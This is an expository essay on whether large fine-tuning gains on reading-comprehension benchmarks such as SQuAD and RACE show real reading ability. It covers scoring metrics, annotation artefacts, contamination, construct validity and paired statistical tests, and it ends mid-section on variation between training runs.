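# Do large fine-tuning gains on reading-comprehension benchmarks show real ability or adaptation to the dataset?

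## Reading-comprehension benchmarks and how models are trained for them

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a set of passages with questions and known answers, where each answer should follow from its passage. Researchers use them to measure how well a computer program understands a text. The programs are now mostly language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict words. Many of the highest scores come from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of one task.

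Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 85 on a benchmark where the best older system scored 65. The older system is a specialised baseline, a usually smaller model that was designed or trained for this benchmark and now serves as the comparison. Twenty points is a large gain, and some published gains are larger. The new model's developers conclude that it reads better. Whether that follows depends on what the score measures and on what the training could have taught the model besides reading.

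### Three formats and their scores

One invented passage can illustrate the main formats: "The harbour at Lenby froze in January, so the ferry company moved its boats to the southern dock. Fishermen complained that the dock was too small for everyone."

In the span format, the reader answers a question by marking a stretch of the passage. For example, the answer to "Where did the ferry company move its boats?" might be the phrase "the southern dock". The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs.

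A multiple-choice question on the same passage might be "Why did the fishermen complain?", with the options (A) the ice tore their nets, (B) they had to share a crowded dock, (C) the fares went up and (D) the harbour closed for good. The right answer is B, but the passage doesn't use those words. For *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected 97,687 four-option questions from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers had written the questions to test understanding. Crowdworkers judged that 59.2% of a sample required reasoning within or across sentences, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD in an earlier count.

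The third format is gap filling, or cloze. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced the CNN/Daily Mail benchmark, which uses bullet-point summaries of news articles with one name removed from each. For example, the answer to "Ferry boats leave ___ after January freeze" could be "Lenby". The researchers also replaced all the names with arbitrary markers. Otherwise, a program that knew only which words tend to occur together in the *Daily Mail* could fill the gap in "Can fish oils help fight prostate ___?" without the article. In a later cloze benchmark, ReCAM, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 4*, 2021) removed an abstract word from a one-sentence summary and offered five candidates. They filtered out answers that occur in the passage. "Freeze leads to ___ over dock space" could have the options dispute, culture, victory, growth and silence.

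The usual score for multiple-choice and gap-filling questions is accuracy, the percentage answered correctly. Guessing yields about 25% with four options and 20% with five. Span answers need a more forgiving score, and Rajpurkar and colleagues defined two. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer.

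Take "the southern dock" as the reference and "to the southern dock" as the model's answer. Without articles, the reference has two tokens and the answer three. Exact match is 0. Precision, the share of the answer's tokens that occur in the reference, is 2/3. Recall, the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the answer, is 2/2. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

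If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

F1 gives low scores to correct answers that are longer than the reference answer. "They went to the southern dock because the harbour froze" is correct, but only two of its eight tokens match, so its F1 is 0.4. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared exact match and F1 with the verdicts of language-model judges on four datasets and concluded that both measures underestimate performance. A model that has learned to give short spans therefore has an advantage over one that answers in sentences, even when both have understood the passage.

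### Fine-tuning, step by step

The procedure is easiest to see in BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The first step, pretraining, uses 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The training program hides some of the words, and the network learns to restore them. At the same time, it learns to judge whether one passage follows another. The pretrained network turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text.

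The developers then add an answer layer. For SQuAD it consists of two new vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The program joins question and passage into one sequence, and the network computes a vector T_i for every token i. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_j exp(S·T_j)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the passage. The end works the same way with E. The model's answer is the span from i to j with the highest total S·T_i + E·T_j, provided that j does not come before i. In the large version of BERT each vector has 1,024 entries, so the answer layer adds about two thousand numbers to a network of 340 million.

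The program then learns from labelled examples. For each training question, it compares the predicted probabilities with the start and end that a crowdworker marked, and adjusts S, E and all the pretrained weights to make the marked positions more probable. Devlin and colleagues made three passes through the training questions. About half an hour of training on one specialised chip was enough to reach an F1 of 91.0 on SQuAD's validation questions.

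Other formats need small changes. For multiple choice, developers can build one sequence per option and train the new layer to score the correct option highest. A model that generates text needs only an answer format, such as the letter of the chosen option, and no new layer.

Developers also need questions that the model has not trained on. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of SQuAD's articles to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. Developers use the validation set to make choices while building the model. For example, SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer, and Devlin and colleagues used validation questions to set the threshold at which BERT returns "no answer". The test set is a held-out split, meaning that its questions are used only for testing. Because each article belongs to only one set, a model cannot score on the test set by memorising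 the training passages.

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, write that researchers usually fine-tune a model on a large dataset, test it on a held-out part and conclude from a good score that it has acquired the ability in question. They object that the same crowdworkers' habits appear in both parts. If those habits give answers away, a model can learn to rely on them and score well on the held-out questions without that ability.

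Zero-shot and few-shot tests skip fine-tuning. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question, and a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave 10 to 100 examples to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands. With fixed weights and few examples, a model has less chance to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. However, it may also fail to understand what form of answer the testers want, which is why Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases.

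### From purpose-built networks to general models

When SQuAD appeared in 2016, its creators' best system, a logistic regression on hand-designed features, scored 51.0 F1, compared with 86.8 for humans. Purpose-built neural networks such as the one in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) soon closed much of the gap, and the best published score was 77.8 when *NewsQA* (2016) came out later that year. By December 2018, an ensemble (several models that answer jointly) called nlnet had reached 91.7 on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard, half a point above the human score listed there. BERT's ensemble then reached 93.2, which was 1.5 points above nlnet, its strongest competitor, and 42 points above the 2016 logistic regression.

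| System | Dataset | Score | Human figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2016 | SQuAD 1.0 | 51.0 F1 | 86.8 | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| BERT ensemble, 2018 | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.2 F1 | 91.2 | Devlin and colleagues |
| BERT, single model, 2018 | SQuAD 2.0 | 83.1 F1 | 89.5 | Devlin and colleagues |
| Best fine-tuned model by 2020 | SQuAD 2.0 | 93.0 F1 | 89.5 | Brown and colleagues |
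| GPT-3, few-shot, 2020 | SQuAD 2.0 | 69.8 F1 | 89.5 | Brown and colleagues |
| Gated-Attention Reader, 2017 | RACE, high school | 44.2% | 69.4% (ceiling 94.2%) | Lai and colleagues |
| Best fine-tuned model by 2020 | RACE, high school | 90.0% | 69.4% (ceiling 94.2%) | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3, few-shot, 2020 | RACE, high school | 46.8% | 69.4% (ceiling 94.2%) | Brown and colleagues |

Human scores on these benchmarks depend on how they were measured. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the human attempt and scored it against the others. Most mismatches were over inessential words at the edges of an answer, so a model can beat the human score partly by learning where annotators tend to stop highlighting. The *NewsQA* team measured human performance on SQuAD at 80.7 F1, while Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 90.5 on the validation questions. On RACE,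 the lower number is the accuracy of crowdworkers, who may not all have read carefully, and the 94.2% ceiling is the share of questions that the RACE team judged valid, not a score that a person achieved.

On RACE, the best fine-tuned model scored about 46 points higher than a purpose-built network had three years earlier, more than twice the gain in the opening example. The gap was wider on ReCAM, where Zheng and colleagues reported 25.1% for the Gated-Attention Reader, a purpose-built network, and 95.1% for the best fine-tuned system. Part of that gap may come from how the test was built. The organisers had used the Gated-Attention Reader and two other models to propose the wrong options, so these included mistakes the Gated-Attention Reader was likely to make.

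GPT-3 had roughly five hundred times as many parameters as BERT-Large, but without fine-tuning it trailed the best fine-tuned models by 23 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 43 on the high-school part of RACE. The gap was under six points on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions. Brown and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses but also warned that fine-tuned scores may exaggerate a model's performance on the underlying task, even when the scores are nominally at human level.

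### Where the datasets stand in 2025 and 2026

Even a small fine-tuned model can now score above 90 on SQuAD, which leaves little room for improvement. In 2024, Schlegel and colleagues started with a RoBERTa-base, a modest relative of BERT, that scored 90.4 F1 on the validation questions. Recent work uses the older datasets mainly to compare small models during development. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, describes a suite of easy tests for small-scale decisions about training data. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the question-answering part of that suite, which includes SQuAD, to models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, SQuAD scores rose with size from 66.8% to 85.8% for models that work on word pieces and from 71.3% to 90.5% for models that work on raw bytes. These models only had to rank candidate answers by probability,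 so the percentages are not comparable with the F1 scores in the table.

RACE has a similar role. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it as one of its tests of newly pretrained models, again without fine-tuning. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses it to compare pretraining datasets, and selects benchmarks on which scores improve steadily with more training, show little random variation and rank models consistently. A benchmark can meet all three criteria without measuring only reading ability.

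*LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (Alhazmi and Jiang, 2026) directly compares prompted and fine-tuned models. On the first part of ReCAM, GPT-4o reached 64.4% zero-shot, and the best prompted result was 73.6%, from Gemma-2-9B with two examples. A fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, with only 334 million parameters, reached 85.9%, and 90.0% with an added attention layer. Fine-tuning alone cannot explain this result, because RoBERTa-large reached only 64.5% after it. The comparison also somewhat favours the fine-tuned models, because Alhazmi and Jiang report validation scores and used the same questions to choose the learning rate. The prompted models had to answer with a single digit, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at chance, which looks more like trouble with the format than an inability to read. All the prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak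 evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Other explanations of a gain

Better reading is one possible cause of a twenty-point gain, and it can occur together with any of the following.

- The question writers may have left annotation artefacts, regularities in the questions and answers that give the answer away, and some models do answer many questions with the passage removed.
- The model may use the passage through a shortcut, a rule that answers many benchmark questions without the intended reading, such as choosing the phrase beside words that the question repeats.
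- Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or passages in the training data, may have let the model recall material instead of working it out; BERT's pretraining text, for example, included English Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages.
- Fine-tuning provides task familiarity, practice with a kind of question and its format, which can raise a score even if the model has never met a test item.
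- The gain may reflect elicitation, which means that half an hour of fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had and taught it nothing new about reading.
- The new model may simply be larger than the baseline, in which case the gain may owe more to size and pretraining than to the method its developers wish to credit.

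## What counts as a real ability to read

The claim that the model with 85 points reads better than the one with 65 can mean at least four things. It may mean only that the first model answered more questions on this test correctly. Supporting that claim requires only a correct answer key and a fair scoring rule.

A bolder claim is that the model would also do better on further questions of the same kind, by the same sort of writers about the same sort of passage. For this the test questions must be new to the model, and there must be enough of them to rule out luck. If both scores are accuracies on 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is

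√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points. Luck does not produce a gain of 20 points. But the calculation assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test, so it leaves Schlegel and colleagues' objection about crowdworkers' habits untouched.

Developers usually want to claim more than this: that the model reads better across many kinds of passages and questions. For example, it should handle contracts as well as encyclopedia articles, and answer questions about people's motives as well as their names. Testing this claim requires passages and questions unlike the training data. Some may also claim that the model understands what it reads. Researchers disagree about whether correct answers across a wide enough range would establish this, or whether we also need to know how the model arrives at them.

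### A scale of breadth

It is hard to separate real ability from dataset-specific ability. As Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) point out in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, whether a pattern that a model learns counts as bias or knowledge depends on how widely the pattern holds. If the longest option is usually right in one dataset but nowhere else, that pattern is an artefact. The link between "ferry" and "harbour" is a word association, because the two words occur together in most English text. It is common sense that ice keeps boats in port, and this holds in most everyday situations, though not in a story about an icebreaker. Facts about the real world hold more widely still.

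On this view, "dataset-specific" and "real" are the two ends of a scale of breadth, and a gain should be judged by how far from the training data it persists. The scale is rough because a model may cope with new passages but not with new types of question, or the reverse, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. The scale also works better for ranking claims about success than claims about understanding, as the lookup table below will show.

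### Four definitions

In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They regard this as sufficient for understanding but not necessary, since a reader could show understanding in other ways. SQuAD covers only some of the questions this standard calls for, because its incentives encouraged crowdworkers to paraphrase part of the paragraph and replace a noun phrase with a question word. These questions mostly concern who did what in a single sentence, and seldom how the sentences fit together or what the author was trying to achieve.

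The word "arbitrary" is a problem because it allows questions that a careful reader may be unable to answer. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions a country Trump visited, and a question about that country's population. They would exclude such questions, but they also treat background knowledge as a key part of reading and admit that the boundary is fuzzy. An older definition by Christopher Burges, which Sugawara and colleagues quote, covers only the questions that most native speakers could answer. This settles which questions count, but it makes a medical abstract very easy to "comprehend", because most native speakers could answer few questions about one. Testers can also ask only a sample of the possible questions, and a model may answer those through shortcuts.

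Sugawara and colleagues define reading as building a mental representation of the text, following the construction–integration model, an influential psychological theory of human reading. In that theory, a reader decodes words and syntax, forms propositions and links neighbouring ones, and then connects everything, along with background knowledge, into a coherent picture called a situation model. In one of their examples, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and ends up in a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" requires only the words of one sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" should require working out who "she" refers to and that the climb was an escape. Saying what would have happened had the mother been awake requires the situation model, because the passage never describes that case.

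Such an account needs questions that can't be answered by shortcuts, and these are hard to write. As Sugawara and colleagues point out, a reader might answer the question about where the princess wandered just by looking for a place. They suggest removing the feature that a question is supposed to test and checking whether people can still answer it. If they can, the question doesn't require that feature.

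Sugawara and colleagues do not ask machines to mimic human comprehension, but a sceptic can ask the more basic question of why lacking a human-like situation model should count against a machine that answered every question correctly by some other route. And if the route does matter, answers alone are poor evidence of which one the machine took.

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, think that test designers have tried to make tests difficult without first specifying the content a reader must extract. For stories, they propose four groups of questions: where things are, what happens when, how events cause other events, and how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions. Many of the answers are too obvious for an examiner to ask about. For example, when the dog Rover runs out into the rain and straight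 back in, a reader should know that Rover was briefly outside, that rain makes things outside wet, and that most dogs would rather stay dry.

A pilot version of the test was tried on XLNet, a pretrained language model that had scored 81.75% on RACE after fine-tuning. It consisted of 201 new multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE's validation set. XLNet scored 37%, where chance was 15% and two human readers averaged 96%. Each question also had at least one reworded variant. When credit required answering every version of a question correctly, XLNet scored 20% and the humans 93%. Because the stories came from RACE, a change of genre cannot explain the drop from XLNet's RACE score.

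However, two stories are a small sample, and the question writers built wrong options out of words from the passage, which would hurt a model that matches words. The result dates from 2020 and doesn't show what current models can do. It does show that a model could score high on RACE and still fail questions about much of what the stories contained.

The list of contents is an incomplete definition, and Dunietz and colleagues call it a floor. It leaves out a story's message, and contracts or instruction manuals would need their own lists. Developers could also train models on questions written to the list, which would raise the same doubts about practice with a question format.

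Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a general account of capability and do not discuss reading in particular. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried, where "trying" implies no will or intention. More exactly, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling outputs, under which the outputs best explained as directed at the task are reliably successful across a range of questions.

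An evaluator can test whether an output is directed at the task by editing the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. In the passage about Lenby, replacing "southern dock" with "northern dock" should change the answer to where the ferry company moved its boats, but replacing "complained" with "grumbled" should not. Outputs that fail this test do not count as attempts, and the evaluator discards them before judging reliability.

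In that last step, a motivated evaluator could discard enough outputs to make a model that reads poorly look reliable on the few that remain. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but they set no threshold. They also concede that their test cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same answers, and they suggest that "genuine" understanding and mere sensitivity to word statistics may be such a pair. Applying the test to reading is also difficult because few rewordings of a passage leave its meaning entirely unchanged.

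### Four test cases

The definitions give different verdicts on awkward cases. The papers mostly do not discuss these cases, so the verdicts below are inferred from the definitions as stated.

| Case | Answers any question (Gardner and colleagues) | Builds a situation model (Sugawara and colleagues) | Extracts specified content (Dunietz and colleagues) | Succeeds when it tries (Harding and Sharadin) |
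|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | Yes | No | Yes, judging by answers | Yes, on the behavioural test |
| Pupil drilled on past papers | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | For exam-like questions |
| Good with news, bad with fiction | For news passages | Depends on the source of the answers | Not for stories | For news |
| Reads well, wrong answer format | Yes, if a person judges the answers | Yes | Yes, if a person judges the answers | Yes, if some prompt fixes the format |

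The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. A reading version would store the answer to every question about every passage up to some length. It would satisfy Gardner and colleagues' postulate, but many people would deny that it understands anything. Anyone who shares that intuition must accept that understanding depends on how a reader produces its answers, not only on the range of questions it can answer.

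The lookup-table case matters less for actual models, because none could store a complete table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a model that succeeds on many varied and truly new passages must be doing something other than looking up whole passages. But a model can contain a partial table, for passages and questions it was trained on. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who appears to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has merely memorised the label of each vase in the test. They would be willing to say that he can detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase there is, but not if he would fail on a new one.

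XLNet's results on RACE look rather like those of a pupil who has practiced on so many past exams that the next one holds few surprises. Such a pupil may have learned only the examiners' habits, or may also have learned to read well. Another exam from the same examiners would not show which, but unfamiliar questions about the same passages might.

The model that is good at news and bad at fiction may be able to read news but have trouble with stories, or it may partly be answering from memory. Dunietz and colleagues favour fiction as a test because a model cannot find the events of a made-up story elsewhere in its training text, whereas news reports often repeat facts that it can find there. Testing the model on a news report with some facts changed would help show which explanation is right. If its answers match the altered report, its skill is narrow but it does use the text. If it gives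 the original facts, even its score on news overstates its reading ability.

In the wrong-format case, the score is instead too low. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, encountered this when they tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They used zero-shot prompts, whereas HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project, had used few-shot ones. The two projects ranked models quite differently on four benchmarks that required free-text answers and scored them by exact match. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on these four, compared with 0.74 on the ten other benchmarks they shared, though these correlations are crude because the projects had only three models in common. One of the four was bAbI, which asks questions about short texts generated from a simple simulation of characters moving around. Desai and colleagues concluded that the rankings on these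 four benchmarks reflected compliance with an answer format and dropped them.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions, partly because one failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer. If fine-tuning only fixes the format of the model's answers, the gain comes from eliciting an ability the model already had.

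### Construct validity

Psychologists can't observe reading ability or intelligence directly, so they have long asked whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Validity in this sense is a property of the inference drawn from a score, a point that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. For example, a RACE score may be good evidence of how well a model does on English exams for Chinese pupils but poor evidence of how well it would read a lease.

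Bean and colleagues build on a definition by Raji and colleagues (2021) and split a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In SQuAD the phenomenon is reading comprehension, the task is marking a span, and the metrics are exact match and F1. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that researchers should state explicitly what an everyday concept covers before designing a test for it, a step that machine-learning researchers tend to skip. Any of the four definitions above could serve as that statement for reading, and they would lead to different tests.

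Benchmark developers often skip at least part of this work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

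Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its creators attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, so a higher score could partly reflect better reading. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics questions, but want more clarity when people extend that interpretation to logical reasoning. People make a similar extension when they treat success on SQuAD questions as evidence of general reading ability.

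Another way to check a reading test's validity is to compare its scores with those on other tests. They should agree with scores on other reading tests (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues, who list Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who have argued for applying these checks to AI benchmarks, carried them out on a large scale. Among benchmarks of comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, those testing different concepts often ranked models as similarly as those testing the same concept. In a narrower comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

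The correlations Desai and colleagues found do not show that reading benchmarks fail to measure reading, because strong models tend to be strong at everything and the analysis did not remove that general factor. They also tested general-purpose models without fine-tuning them on each benchmark, and their correlations were not designed to detect cases where a model trained on one reading dataset improves on that dataset alone. Still, their results make it risky to interpret a gain on a comprehension benchmark as a gain in comprehension specifically, since a generally better model or one that handles the format better could produce the same gain.

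### Is a narrow skill still a real one?

A developer might reply that none of this matters much, because a narrow skill is still a skill. This is partly right. A company that wants a chatbot to look up answers in product documentation may need little more than the ability to answer questions like those in SQuAD, and Dunietz and colleagues accept that existing tasks may be good enough for such uses. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that a model has only in a particular setting. Kevin's skill, for example, would be enough for work at an auction house that handled only vases he had seen before.

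I think the reply holds only where the skill depends on something users will supply, and the developer should accept that limit too. Manuals do contain short passages that answer customers' questions, so a model that has learned to find them has learned something useful. But customers do not supply four answer options of which the longest is usually right. A gain that depends on clues of that kind raises the test score without improving the model's ability to read.

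Even a useful narrow skill supports only a narrow claim. The developer has to say which passages and questions the claim covers and show that the test resembles them, a property psychologists call ecological validity. Otherwise, even a long record of correct answers doesn't show how the model will handle unfamiliar passages and questions.

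## What a comparison with smaller baselines measures

A developer who concludes from a 20-point lead over smaller baselines that the new model reads better relies on six premises:

1. The difference is not noise from the choice of questions or from luck in training.
2. The baselines had a fair chance, meaning that someone trained and tuned them about as carefully as the new model.
3. The benchmark requires reading, which researchers can test by removing the passage or by editing it so that the answer changes.
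4. The test items are new to the model, which they can test by searching its training data or by writing fresh questions.
5. The gain is not mere practice with the format, which they can test by giving every model the same task training before the comparison.
6. The gain carries over to other texts, which they can test on other datasets.

If one premise fails, the model may still read better than the smaller baselines, but its lead over them is no longer evidence that it does. A premise can also fail for only part of a gain.

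Large gains sometimes fail the later tests. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), fine-tuned versions of a mathematics model led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead largely disappeared once all models had equal preparation. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that scored 63.1% on the question format it was trained on, while its base model scored 21.7%. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model scored 6.6% and the base model 70.0%.

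The premises about noise and fair baselines come first because, if either fails, there may be no gain left to explain.

### Four scores and four differences

Suppose a small model scores 30% on a benchmark of four-option questions before fine-tuning, barely above chance, and 66% after. A large model scores 72% before and 86% after. Its developers advertise a gain of 20 points over the fine-tuned small model.

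| Comparison | Difference | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small model, both fine-tuned | 86 − 66 = 20 | The large model does better after fine-tuning, because of its size, its pretraining or more careful tuning |
| Small model, after and before | 66 − 30 = 36 | Fine-tuning raised the small model's score on this benchmark |
| Large model, after and before | 86 − 72 = 14 | Fine-tuning raised the large model's score on this benchmark |
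| Large and small model, neither fine-tuned | 72 − 30 = 42 | The large model does better when prompted, perhaps partly because it follows the answer format |

Both models were fine-tuned, so the advertised 20-point gap between them does not measure the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap from 42 points to 20.

Fine-tuning raises the large model's score by 14 points, but that doesn't mean it accounts for 14 points of the model's lead, because the baseline was fine-tuned too. The developers might reply that without fine-tuning their model would lead by only 6 points (72 against 66), but that comparison removes fine-tuning from the large model and not from the baseline.

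Fine-tuning removed about half of each model's errors, cutting the small model's error rate from 70% to 34% and the large model's from 28% to 14%. The small model gained more points (36 versus 14), but the large model started at 72% correct, so it could have gained at most 28.

The starting score matters just as much with real models. In *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs*, Abdelghaffar, Alansary and Hamdi (2026) fine-tuned twelve models on SQuAD and scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) went from 3.3 to 86.8, while StableLM-2 (1.6 billion) went from 59.8 to 65.4. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base's new answer layer picks spans more or less at random, so the score of 3.3 gives almost no information about what the pretrained network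 could do. The 83-point gain therefore doesn't mean that the model learned to read during fine-tuning.

The larger model also finished 21 points lower, so larger models do not always score higher after fine-tuning. But Abdelghaffar and colleagues used one training setup for all twelve models, and it may have suited some better than others.

A larger model can also have the weaker score before fine-tuning. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), fine-tuning on Arabic clearly improved GPT-OSS-120B but barely improved the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Only models with weak starting scores improved by a large amount.

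### Separating size, pretraining and tuning

The 20-point gap in the invented example could come from the large model's parameters, its pretraining text or the effort its developers put into tuning. Two more models would help separate these causes. One would combine the large model's architecture with the small model's pretraining text, and the other would do the reverse. All four models need the same amount of pretraining and an equally thorough search for good fine-tuning settings.

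Suppose the large architecture scores 75% after fine-tuning when pretrained on the small model's text, and the small architecture scores 80% when pretrained on the large model's text. The small model itself scores 66% and the large model 86%. If we change the size first and then the text, size accounts for 9 points of the gain (66 to 75) and text for 11 (75 to 86). If we change the text first, text accounts for 14 points (66 to 80) and size for only 6 (80 to 86). Both splits are valid because extra parameters add more points with one text than with the other, so the developers should publish all four scores rather than a single split.

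Such runs are expensive, and developers seldom do the full set. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) did part of it in *RoBERTa*, keeping BERT-Large's architecture but changing the pretraining. On the SQuAD 2.0 validation questions, BERT-Large had scored 81.8 F1. Their version scored 87.3 with a similar collection of text, 87.7 with ten times as much text, and 89.4 when it was also trained for five times as many steps. On RACE, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 83.2%. Two models of almost the same size can therefore differ by 11 points.

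Most of the SQuAD gain came before Liu and colleagues added any text, but the amount of training may still have mattered. Their first version processed roughly three times as many sequences as BERT, taking a tenth as many steps with about 32 times as many sequences in each. They also point out that their larger text collection was more diverse, so their runs cannot separate the effects of quantity and variety.

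The retraining also cut XLNet's lead over BERT on SQuAD 2.0 from 6 points to half a point. XLNet had scored 87.8 after pretraining on the same kind of text as BERT. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", which made it a weak baseline for later work.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A test contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked, so a model's score depends partly on which ones they chose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard methods for estimating this sampling error. For a model that answers 80% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the standard error is

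√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either way.

When two models answer the same questions, a paired test gives a more precise comparison. Suppose one model scores 84% and another 82% on 1,000 questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. But suppose both models get 790 questions right and 130 wrong. On the other 80, the better model alone is right 50 times and the weaker one 30 times. The standard error of the paired difference is then

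√(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)² / 1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 points. McNemar's test uses the same idea and looks only at the 80 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Two equally good models should split them about 40 to 40, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree. Miller's formula gives about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, if the variance of the score differences is 1/9. For answers marked right or wrong, that variance means the models disagree on about 11% of the questions. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* uses McNemar's test with 100 questions per language, which by this standard is enough to detect only large gains.

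All this assumes that the questions are independent, but reading-comprehension benchmarks usually ask several about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten on ten passages. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for this. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumes independence. On the high-school part of RACE, which has about three questions per passage, it was 1.10 times.

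A 20-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, even after the correction for DROP. On 1,000 questions, the correction raises the standard error from 1.9 points to 5.7, and a 20-point gap is still 3.5 times the standard error. A 5-point gap would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

Published error estimates are often too small, when papers report them at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for estimating error, cites earlier work showing that many standard language-processing test sets are too small to reliably detect the effects that papers report.

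Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely, a problem that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses. The twelve models in Abdelghaffar and colleagues' experiment form 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would still find about three "significant" differences on average. A developer who highlights only the most favourable pair should correct for the other 65 comparisons.

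### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning involves chance that more test questions cannot remove. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the initial weights of the answer layer and the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models.

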